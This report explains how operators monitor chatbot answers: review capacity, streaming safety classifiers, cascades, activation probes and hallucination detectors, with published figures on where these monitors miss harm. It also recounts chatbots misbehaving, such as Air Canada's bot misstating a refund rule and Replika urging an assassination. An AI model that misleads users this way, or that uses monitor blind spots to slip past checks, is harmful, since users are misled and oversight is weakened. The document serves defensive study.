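# Real-time monitoring of chatbot answers and the cost of human review

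## What monitoring a chatbot involves and how much there is to read

A chatbot is a program that answers people's questions in conversation. Older chatbots matched each question to a reply that an employee had approved in advance. Newer ones use a large language model, which composes a new reply each time by predicting which words should come next. Companies often connect the model to their own documents, so that the software searches for relevant passages and the model writes a reply from them. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, warns that as the collection of documents grows, the search becomes less likely to find all the relevant ones, and the model may misstate its sources or make something up.

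When a chatbot produces a reply, nobody at the company has read it. Operators try to make up for this by monitoring, which means having programs or people examine the replies to stop, correct, or at least count the bad ones. What operators can achieve depends a good deal on when they check the replies and how much there is to read.

### Before release, during streaming, after release

Before release, the system holds back the finished answer until an automatic check or a person approves it. An automatic check is any program that examines a question or an answer and passes, flags or blocks it. Approval by a person is called review before release. This is the only point at which monitoring can keep the whole answer from the user, but it makes the user wait. Stanley and Lettie place both kinds of check between the writing of an answer and its display. They also note that the operator can send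 high-stakes questions to preapproved replies, which gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake.

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text a few words at a time as the model writes. A program can check the text as it appears and cut the answer off, but the user may already have read what is on the screen. Cutting it off helps a lot when the danger builds up over many lines, as in a set of instructions whose crucial step comes late, but less when the fault is one false sentence near the top. A person could hardly read fast enough to keep up with the stream.

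Once an answer has been released to the user, a check can only limit the consequences of a mistake. A correction may still prevent a loss if it arrives before the user acts. If it arrives later, the operator can offer a refund or an apology, and can fix the document or setting that caused the mistake so that the next customer gets a better answer. By reviewing released answers, the operator also learns how often its chatbot is wrong, which it needs to know to judge its other checks.

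### Wrong answers and harmful content

A wrong answer is one that is false, unsupported by the operator's sources or contrary to its policy, whatever its tone. Harmful content is material that a provider forbids even if it is accurate, such as weapons instructions or encouragement of self-harm. An answer can be both wrong and harmful, or only one of these, as with accurate weapons instructions or a polite reply that gives the wrong refund deadline. Stanley and Lettie, who sorted 52 incidents from a public database of AI failures, separate false information from information that enables malicious acts and from toxic content. They mention a Meta chatbot that named a Dutch politician when a user asked who was a terrorist.

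Another of their cases involves harmful content. By their account, Replika, a companion chatbot, convinced a user to attempt to assassinate the Queen of England. A reader can tell from the wording alone that something is wrong with a message encouraging a killing, without checking any documents, and a program can learn to look for similar wording.

The standard example of a wrong answer is much more ordinary. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, but employees later told him that the airline did not allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The chatbot's answer, reproduced by the law firm Lerners, asked customers who had "already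 travelled" to apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". It named the right form and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. That page ruled out retroactive claims, but Moffatt did not open it.

Nothing in that answer looks suspicious. It is polite and specific, and a correct answer about a fare with a 90-day window would have read the same way. Stanley and Lettie observe that language models typically present their output as reliable even when it is not. To find the error, a checker has to compare the answer with the policy page, so both people and programs take longer to check for wrong answers than for harmful content.

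### Measuring a check

Checks make two kinds of mistake. They miss bad answers, and they flag good ones. A flag marks an answer for further examination, and a user or an employee can also raise one. The table shows ten invented answers and what an imaginary check does with them. An answer is "bad" if it has the fault the check is meant to find.

| Answer | Is it bad? | Does the check flag it? | Outcome |
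|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Rightly passed |
| 2 | No | Yes | False alarm |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Caught |
| 4 | No | No | Rightly passed |
| 5 | No | No | Rightly passed |
| 6 | Yes | No | Missed |
| 7 | No | No | Rightly passed |
| 8 | No | Yes | False alarm |
| 9 | No | No | Rightly passed |
| 10 | No | No | Rightly passed |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are bad, here two of ten, or 20%. Recall is the share of bad answers that the check flags, here one of two, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of good answers that the check flags, here two of eight, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, here one of three, or 33%.

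Recall and the false positive rate describe the check, but precision also depends on the traffic and can fall sharply when bad answers are rare. The example used from here on is a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a day, with one answer to check in each. If 2% of those answers are wrong, the chatbot gives 2,000 wrong answers and 98,000 good ones a day. These figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy and don't describe a real company.

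Now put the imaginary check to work on this traffic, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged. It catches 1,000 of the 2,000 wrong answers. It also flags 24,500 good ones. Of its 25,500 flags fewer than 4% are justified, so an employee would have to open about 25 flagged conversations to find one wrong answer. (A useless check that passed everything would meanwhile be correct about 98% of the answers, which is why overall accuracy says so little here.)

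### How much there is to read

The assumed chatbot is tiny compared with the largest public one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, repeated that number on 2 November and put the total 60 days earlier at 1 billion. He summarized this as 100 million new users every 30 days, which is probably only a rough average, since the company had already reached 1.2 billion by late September.

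A reviewer reads messages, and the available message counts are more than a year old. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) counted 2,627 million messages a day from users on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year before. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report that relays CNBC, gives a figure of more than 3 billion a day, including business and education plans, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Reading 2,627 million messages at one minute each would take about 44 million hours. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations and had language models classify one message from each, and no human saw the text.

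One can only guess the current figure. In July 2025 those 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, about 26 each. If 1.2 billion people write at the same rate, they send roughly 4.4 billion messages a day. That may be low. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

### The capacity condition

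Whether people can keep up with such a volume is a matter of simple multiplication. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time that one output takes at the depth the institution requires, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. C is the review budget, in hours. For the assumed chatbot, with V at 100,000 a day, every minute of L adds about 1,667 hours of daily work. The staff and money this implies are a subject of their own.

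L covers more than reading. Naito splits it into triage (working out what kind of statement it is, and so which standard applies), judgment (applying the standard) and response (acting on the result). For the Air Canada answer, a reviewer would have to notice that a friendly sentence stated a rule, compare the rule with the policy page, and then write to the customer. Better models may reduce the work of judgment, but they do little for triage or response.

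When V × L exceeds C, reviewers must leave some outputs unread or read all of them less carefully, and in both cases they miss more errors. Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when a promotion cut the hours an examiner had for each application, the examiner searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid on average.

His main result concerns growth. Suppose the load V × L grows by a fixed percentage g each year, while hiring adds a fixed number of reviewer hours each year, equal to a fraction a of the original capacity. Let s be the ratio of capacity to load at the start. The load catches up with capacity after t years, where

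(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at)

The left side compounds and the right side rises in a straight line, so the load always exceeds capacity eventually. If capacity stays flat after the start (a = 0), the formula reduces to t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g). Doubling capacity then delays the shortfall by ln(2) / ln(1 + g) years, which is the time the load takes to double. At 30% growth a year, this is 2.6 years. To gain another 2.6 years, the operator must double capacity again, to four times the original staff. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load, equivalent to a twentyfold increase in capacity, delays the shortfall by only 11.4 years.

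Hiring steadily also helps somewhat. On Naito's equation, an operator that starts with twice the capacity it needs and adds a tenth of its original staff every year would hit the limit after about 3.9 years instead of 2.6. Slower growth helps more: with flat capacity, cutting growth from 30% to 15% a year multiplies the remaining time by nearly 1.9. ChatGPT's consumer messages grew much faster, multiplying by 5.8 between June 2024 and June 2025. At that pace, with the time per message unchanged, twice as many reviewers would be enough for less than five months.

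### How far the result applies to chatbots

The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, but the premises are uncertain. He presents the paper as theoretical and the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis. Nobody has measured L or C for the patent offices, courts and scientific journals he has in mind. He also limits the argument to fields where four things are all true: errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a human reviewer or the deploying organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit.

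Chatbots clearly meet the condition about responsibility. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that the tribunal found Air Canada owed a duty of care to people who used its chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. But the damages were $650.88, roughly the difference between two fares, which is far from severe or irreversible harm. A chatbot that gives medical advice comes closer to that condition. A program can mechanically check a refund deadline against a table of deadlines, but for many customer questions there is no such table to check the answer against.

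Open submission is the condition that chatbots are least certain to meet. Anyone can write to a public chatbot with almost no effort or expense. But the operator produces the answers and can narrow the range of topics, fall back on preapproved replies or limit how much each user may ask. Naito excludes AI-assisted medical diagnosis by a fixed staff because the institution controls its own caseload. A customer-service chatbot falls somewhere between that clinic and a patent office. Its traffic tends to follow the number of customers, who bring in revenue that can pay for reviewers. If review capacity also grows at a compound rate, and at least as fast as the load, Naito's formula gives no date of overload.

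A larger difference is that a patent office has to examine every application, whereas a chatbot operator can set V itself by choosing which answers a person reads and leaving the rest to automatic checks. Naito objects to this kind of delegation. He argues that when an accountable person relies on an unverified program to approve something, they certify what no one has reviewed. The objection has force, but an operator can partly answer it by having people read a sample of the answers and measuring what the program missed.

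So the capacity condition probably does not make human review of chatbots unworkable. It does limit the number of conversations people can read to C divided by L, and for a fixed team that limit stays the same as traffic grows. If the assumed chatbot's traffic rose by 30% a year, a team that now reads 1% of conversations would read only 0.5% after 2.6 years. The number of wrong answers would also have doubled by then, unless the chatbot had become more accurate.

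## Screening for harmful content while the answer is being written

If people can read only 1% of conversations, programs have to check the other 99%. A program can examine every answer if it keeps up with the chatbot and costs little enough to run on all the traffic. Developers have largely met both requirements for at least a few kinds of harmful content.

### Whole answers, sentences and tokens

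A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The automatic check is usually a second, smaller model that reads the text as the first model writes it. How long the user waits depends on how much text the check needs before it produces a result.

The simplest method is to hold back the whole answer and check it once the model has finished. The check can then use the full text as context, but the user sees nothing in the meantime.

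Checking by sentence works as follows:

1. The software collects tokens in a hidden buffer until a sentence is complete.
2. It sends the question and everything written so far to the check.
3. While the check runs, the model carries on writing the next sentence into the buffer.
4. If the check passes the text, the software displays the sentence. If not, it stops the model, and the user never sees the flagged sentence.

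The screen is therefore always about a sentence behind the model.

A check can also run after every token. This can stop a harmful answer earliest, but the check has to run far more often and judge incomplete sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that verdicts on incomplete sentences are unstable, and they built a sentence-level check instead.

They estimated the delays in a simulation that replayed test answers. The average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks of about 10 tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Checking only the finished answer added 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model to check each chunk added 576 milliseconds. With the buffer, the model kept writing during the checks, so only the last one caused a delay, again of 36 milliseconds.

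This comparison covers only when the answer ends, which makes the whole-answer check look as good as the buffered one. Users also notice when the answer starts. The table shows both times for a model that writes 80 tokens a second, calculated from the averages that Yu and colleagues report. The times exclude network delays and the time the model needs to read the question.

| Method | First words appear after | Answer is complete after |
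|---|---|---|
| No check | 13 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Whole answer, held back | 2,036 ms | 2,036 ms |
| By sentence, model pauses | 161 ms | 2,576 ms |
| By sentence, buffered | 161 ms | 2,036 ms |

With a buffer, the user waits about a sixth of a second for the first words instead of two seconds.

### Keeping up with the model

Whether a check can keep pace depends on a simple ratio:

r = time per verdict / time per generated token

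Suppose the check examines every token, and let r be the time it takes to check a token divided by the time the model takes to write one. If r is below 1, the result for one token arrives before the model has finished the next, so the software can block that next token, though the token that triggered the block may already be on the screen. If r is above 1, the check falls steadily behind. By the time the model has written N tokens, only N / r of them have been checked. At r = 1.5, the check has reached only token 100 when a 150-token answer is complete.

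Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, measured this ratio for several checks, which took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per verdict. r ranged from 0.243 to 0.969 for a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and from 0.024 to 0.096 for one with 70 billion. These ratios imply that the smaller model wrote about 100 tokens a second and the larger one about 10. All the checks therefore kept up easily with the larger model, but the slowest only just kept up with the smaller one.

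A slower check can still keep up if it judges several tokens at once. For chunks of k tokens, the condition becomes

time per verdict / (k × time per token) < 1

When a chatbot writes 80 tokens a second, the 36-millisecond check from *SentGuard* takes 2.9 times as long as writing a single token, which is too slow to keep up. Checking chunks of ten tokens lowers that ratio to 0.29. At 320 tokens a second, the chatbot writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the ratio rises to 1.15 and the check falls about 5 milliseconds further behind with every chunk. In the simulation, the total delay grew to 102.5 milliseconds, which few people would notice, but a faster chatbot or a slower check would increase it.

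Faster hardware could help. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, claim that a chip designed by their company, Exstill, would return a safety verdict in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a current Nvidia processor. Exstill has not yet manufactured the chip, so its speeds are estimates from circuit designs.

Flagging harmful text quickly doesn't help if the software fails to act on the flag. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a fault in an early system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot. The check flagged harmful text correctly, but an error elsewhere let testers receive up to 128 more tokens. Operators therefore have to measure the full delay between the flag and the moment the answer stops on the user's screen.

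Delays are much longer when the chatbot's own model does the checking. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) found at Nvidia that median latency rose by 17% when the model examined the user's input in parallel with writing the answer, and by 48% when it reviewed its finished draft before releasing it. They timed harmless requests, so neither figure includes the time to rewrite a bad answer. Their checks looked for conflicts between instructions rather than harmful content, so only the timings are relevant here.

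The parallel check is quicker, but it examines only the input, so it misses faults that first appear in the answer. A small specialised model can check the answer too and still take less time. The buffered check adds 36 milliseconds to a two-second answer, which is less than 2%, although the two sets of measurements come from different hardware and tasks.

### How early a check recognises harm

Even a fast check may need to see most of an answer before it recognises a problem. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied how early a model can recognise harmful content. They collected 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, labelled individual words in the harmful answers, and trained a model called the Streaming Content Monitor to check each token as it appears. During training, the model also learned whether the complete answer was harmful, which helped it predict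 whether a partial answer would turn out to be harmful.

The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. It caught about half of them within the first 10% of the text, and over 80% within the first 30%. Its main score, macro F1, was above 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for harmful answers with the F1 for harmless ones. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, had a recall of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 2.3%.

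Training on partial text mattered a great deal, because a model trained only on complete texts misclassifies text that breaks off in the middle. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran unfinished answers through a model of the same size that was trained only on finished ones. Its recall was slightly higher, at 98.4%, but it flagged 37% of the harmless answers.

An operator can choose how many suspicious tokens the monitor must detect before it stops the answer. Raising this number from one to ten increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a strict setting for children's products and a more tolerant one for customer service, where interruptions annoy people.

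These precision figures would not hold on real traffic, where harmful answers are much rarer than in the dataset, in which they make up about 44% of answers. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, a recall of 97.2% and a false positive rate of 2.3% would give a precision of about 4%.

The sentence-level check raises similar questions. Across five test sets, Yu and colleagues found that it caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe ones. Repeated checking probably contributes to this second figure, since a safe answer counts as a false alarm if the check flags it at any point. Suppose each of 16 checks had an independent 0.5% chance of flagging a safe answer. Together they would stop 7.7% of safe answers. (Real checks on the same answer are not independent, so this only illustrates the effect.)

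If almost all of the assumed customer-service chatbot's answers were harmless, a false positive rate of 7.41% would interrupt about 7,400 of its 100,000 daily conversations, which no operator would accept. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the test sets concentrate on sensitive subjects and customers mostly ask about things like refunds, but the operator would need to measure it on its own traffic.

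Kavumba and colleagues took another approach and trained their check to forecast. For each partial answer in the training data, they had four language models write four continuations each. A separate safety model scored every completed answer between 0 and 1, and the average of the 16 scores became the target:

risk = (score 1 + score 2 + ... + score 16) / 16

A harmless opening gets a low target if it usually leads to a harmless answer, even if one particular answer turned out to be harmful. The target is high when an opening nearly always leads to a harmful answer, even if no forbidden sentence has appeared yet.

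The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful answers by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Calling the 92.6% "on time" is generous, since most of a harmful sentence could already be on the screen. In 91% of the answers, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the answer, so the test mainly measures how well the model recognises harm at once. It gives less evidence about answers that start well and turn harmful later.

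A forecast may also stop an answer that would have been harmless. The check wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers that share much of their vocabulary with unsafe requests. When Kavumba and colleagues trained a version on the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average, it missed fewer harmful answers (3.8%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (6.8%).

### Sending only suspicious text to a costlier check

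More capable checks tend to make fewer mistakes, but running one on all traffic is expensive. A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and a costlier check only on what the cheap one flags. Its average cost per conversation is

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the costlier one, and p the share of traffic that the cheap check sends on.

Anthropic's newer paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives figures for this formula. In its cascade, the first check used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of traffic. Setting c₁ at 1 and c₂ at 3 gives a total of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. The first check accounts for 1 / 1.3, or 77%, of that total, which matches the share reported in the paper. Running the second check on all traffic would use 3, so the cascade saves more than half the compute.

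The first check, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms because the user notices nothing unless the second check also flags the answer. Its misses are more serious, since the second check runs only on what the first one flags. The share of harmful answers that the cascade catches (its recall) is the share the first check flags multiplied by the share of those that the second also flags. If both figures are 95%, the cascade catches about 90%. Developers therefore set the first check to flag too much rather than too little, and Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which it flagged the vast majority of their known harmful examples.

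Halving p from 10% to 5% would lower the cost only from 1.3 to 1.15, while halving the cost of the cheap check would lower the total to 0.8. The best place to look for further savings is therefore the check that runs on everything, and developers have found one that is almost free.

### Probes

A language model produces each token through a series of calculations, layer by layer. The intermediate results, called activations, are lists of numbers that contain a good deal of information about what the text means. A probe is a small classifier that reuses these activations, so it doesn't have to work out the meaning again from the words, as a separate model would.

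The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers find the weights by training on examples of harmful and harmless conversations.

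Screening with a probe takes very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the model's layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe was trained on scores averaged over 16 tokens, because a single odd token can produce a high score by chance. The training was also designed to let the probe classify a harmless opening as harmless even when the rest of the conversation was not. In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain forbidden weapons information, the probe did almost as well as a separate check based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it had more false alarms on legitimate scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes,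 and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

In Anthropic's final system, the probe is the first stage of a cascade. It scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% to the separate check, and the final decision combines the two scores. With c₁ close to zero, the formula gives a compute requirement of 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, about an eighth of the 1.3 for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report roughly an eightfold reduction, so the simple formula describes the real system quite well.

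Not every operator can use a check based on activations. As Kavumba and colleagues point out, such a check requires access to the inside of the model, and developers have to fit it to that particular model. A company that rents a model over the internet generally receives only text, so it has to rely on whatever probes the provider runs or use a check that analyzes the text.

### From 23.7% to about 1%

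The first version of Constitutional Classifiers shows how much these methods have lowered the cost. Sharma and colleagues had a language model generate training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used these examples to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the answer. With a version aimed at chemical-weapons information, the chatbot refused over 95% of test attempts to obtain forbidden material, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

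A year later, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Their "exchange" check reads each answer together with the question. Operating costs in the table are relative to the earlier design, which is set at 100. The last column shows how many serious failures hired testers found per million attempts.

| Design | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures per million attempts |
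|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange check on everything | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The newest design uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange check, the most compute-intensive of the four, and this is the saving that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. It uses about 29 times less than the earlier design, which is still a very large saving. If the earlier design added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured to the compute needed to run the chatbot, the newest one would add 3.5% as much, or about 0.8%. This is only a rough estimate, because the protected models and the checks changed in the meantime.

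The refusal rate improved less than the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests, because the earlier type of design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when the team tested it again. The system that uses the least compute also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real Claude traffic, on which Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts without acting on them. At the same rates, the assumed chatbot's 100,000 daily conversations would lead to 5,500 uses of the more compute-intensive check and 50 refusals.

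The last column of the table is based on very few failures. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the newest system, and five in 569,000 on the cascade of two models. The cascade's rate would produce about 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, so finding just one is weak evidence that the newest system is safer. Still, the large saving does not seem to have made it noticeably worse.

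### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes similar work at Google DeepMind, which has already informed the live use of probes in Google's Gemini models. The probes in the paper detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They examine only the user's input, so they can act before the answer starts but cannot detect when an answer becomes harmful. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model make the same judgment.

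Cyber misuse is hard for any check to detect because harmful requests resemble the questions that programmers and security staff ask every day. The table compares the team's chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model given written instructions for the same task.

| Test prompts | Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
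| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short harmful prompts | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Harm that emerges over several messages | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |

Neither the probe nor the language model is always better. The probe is weakest when harmful intent develops gradually over a conversation, where it misses about twice as many cases as the language model.

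Very long prompts caused the most trouble during development. A basic linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful requests inside long prompts, because one harmful passage hardly changes the average over several hundred thousand tokens. Kramár and colleagues largely solved this by averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average. This let them train on short prompts only. Training on long ones also worked but cost 22 times as much.

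Kramár and colleagues' cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. It relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and uses the language model only for cases in between. One such cascade had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If the probe is nearly free and prompts cost the same, the cascade formula implies that the language model was used about 2% of the time. The lowest error came from using it about 8% of the time, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the uncertainty ranges overlap for most of these settings.

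### Why a low flag rate proves little about misses

A flag rate of 0.05% is good news for users with harmless questions, who will rarely meet an unjustified refusal. It does not tell the operator how much harmful content got through. A check that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero. In general,

flag rate = recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The operator can observe the flag rate directly, but the three quantities on the right can combine in many ways to produce it. Here are two invented chatbots, each with 100,000 answers and a flag rate of 0.05%:

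| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 100 |
| Caught | 9 | 40 |
| Missed | 1 | 60 |
| Good answers flagged | 41 | 10 |
| Total flags | 50 | 50 |

Chatbot B has the more precise check but a far worse problem. To tell the two chatbots apart, someone has to examine answers that the check did not flag. Tests on known harmful examples also help, but they measure recall only on examples that the developers thought of or their testers produced.

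The low costs also depend on a narrow target. Anthropic's systems screen for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's probes screen for cyber misuse. Few ordinary conversations come close to weapons chemistry, so the probe can clear nearly all of them and p stays small. The probe would have to send on more traffic for a vaguer or more common kind of harm, and once the probe is nearly free, the cost of a cascade rises in proportion to p. Each new kind of harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, also needs its own definition, training examples and tests.

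Wrong answers are even harder to sort this way. All the checks described here would presumably have passed the Air Canada chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares, because it had nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

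## Checking whether an answer is correct before the user sees it

A program can check for weapons instructions using only the text of the conversation. To catch an error like Air Canada's, it also needs something to compare the text with, such as the operator's documents, other answers from the same model, the model's internal activations or another model's assessment.

Researchers usually look for hallucinations, which are statements that a model has made up, but not all wrong answers are hallucinations. If a chatbot copies an answer from an outdated policy page, for example, a program that compares the answer with the page will not catch the error.

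### Comparing the answer with its sources

When a chatbot writes its answer from retrieved passages, a program can check the answer against the same passages. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A detector, which is a language model trained for the task, reads the passages and the whole answer and decides whether the answer contains anything unsupported.
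2. If it does, the software splits the answer into claims, each a single factual statement.
3. A second language model reads the source with each claim and gives a probability that the source supports it.
4. The software flags every claim with a probability below 50%.

In one example, the answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source mentioned the 15 years but not the date, and the claim received a probability of zero.

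They tested the system on RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that six models wrote from supplied passages, in which people have marked the unsupported words. The detector in step 1 needs one extra model call per answer. It caught 78.5% of the answers with unsupported content and flagged 10.0% of the clean ones. These figures come from the best of five training runs, and one of the other four produced a detector that didn't work at all.

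Step 3 needs a call for every claim, and the flagged answers had almost nine claims each. It caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims, but it also flagged about 27% of the supported ones, so only 40.1% of its flags were correct. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar problem with medical answers. In the best of four set-ups, the check caught 47 of the 59 cases that contained a hallucination, but only 50.6% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations. The number of flags was therefore about twice the number of hallucinated claims the check had found.

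Speed is less of a problem. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found that two sizes of an existing detector, which marks unsupported words, took an average of 53 and 81 milliseconds per answer. Their own method took between 60 and 198 milliseconds. In that method, a separate language model, the observer, reads the passages, the question and the finished answer without writing anything, and a probe classifies the observer's activations. A company that rents its chatbot model can't see that model's activations, but it can run its own observer.

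Rathmayr and colleagues score each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1. The probes scored 0.879 to 0.894, the larger detector 0.864, and an average of the two methods up to 0.924. However, 34.9% of the test answers contained unsupported content. On answers from the two models where that rate was about 10%, the best probe's F1 at its standard threshold fell from 0.76 to about 0.40. A customer-service chatbot may well have an even lower rate.

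When a chatbot answers from memory, the checking system has to find its own evidence, which takes longer. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets and found that gathering evidence often accounts for most of the cost. They also found that a method's accuracy depends on the task and on the model that wrote the answers, so an operator can't simply adopt the method that did best in someone else's test.

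### Answering only from approved text

An operator can reduce made-up claims, but not eliminate them, by having the model answer only from approved documents. GPT-4 was given the relevant passages for its RAGTruth answers, and Rathmayr and colleagues note that 9.3% of those answers still contained something the passages did not support. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

A stricter design shows the user only sentences copied from the documents. This stops the chatbot from inventing rules, but it can still quote the wrong one. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried replacing unsupported claims with text from the source, and in one case their software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. Replies that an employee has approved in advance carry the same risk, because the software still has to choose among them. They probably work well for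 refund deadlines and baggage limits, because customers ask about these every day, but they don't help with a question nobody anticipated.

### Asking the model several times

If no source is at hand, a program can ask the model the same question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to wide attention in 2024. The software collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

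H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ...)

where p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates this with a model that is asked for the capital of Canada and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Toronto's share is a half and the other two have a quarter each, so H is 1.5 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing.

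If the model had said Toronto all four times, H would be zero, the most reassuring score possible, and the answer would still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors by asking each question 15 more times and calling an error self-consistent if the model repeated it every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing and sometimes worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so the method may become less useful as models improve.

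A customer-service chatbot seems especially prone to repeating the same error. If its search keeps returning last year's refund policy, the chatbot will probably give last year's deadline every time.

The method is also slow. According to Rathmayr and colleagues, sampling takes seconds and five to ten times as much computation as writing one answer. Its successors try to work with fewer samples. *SENECA* (2026), for instance, estimates entropy from small samples by allowing for outcomes that the sample missed. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* addresses another weakness: models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers very little even when they are unsure. But a better estimate of the variation doesn't help detect an error that the model makes every time.

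### Probes for invented details

A probe on the chatbot's own model doesn't need the extra samples. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing them. They used a language model with web search to check the details in thousands of answers and label each one as supported or not, then trained the probes to predict those labels from the activations. Like the probes for harmful content, these add almost no delay.

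The table shows recall at a false positive rate of 10% for a model with 70 billion parameters. The "adapted" probe comes with small trainable additions to the model, which improve detection but can slightly change its output.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 71% | 95% |

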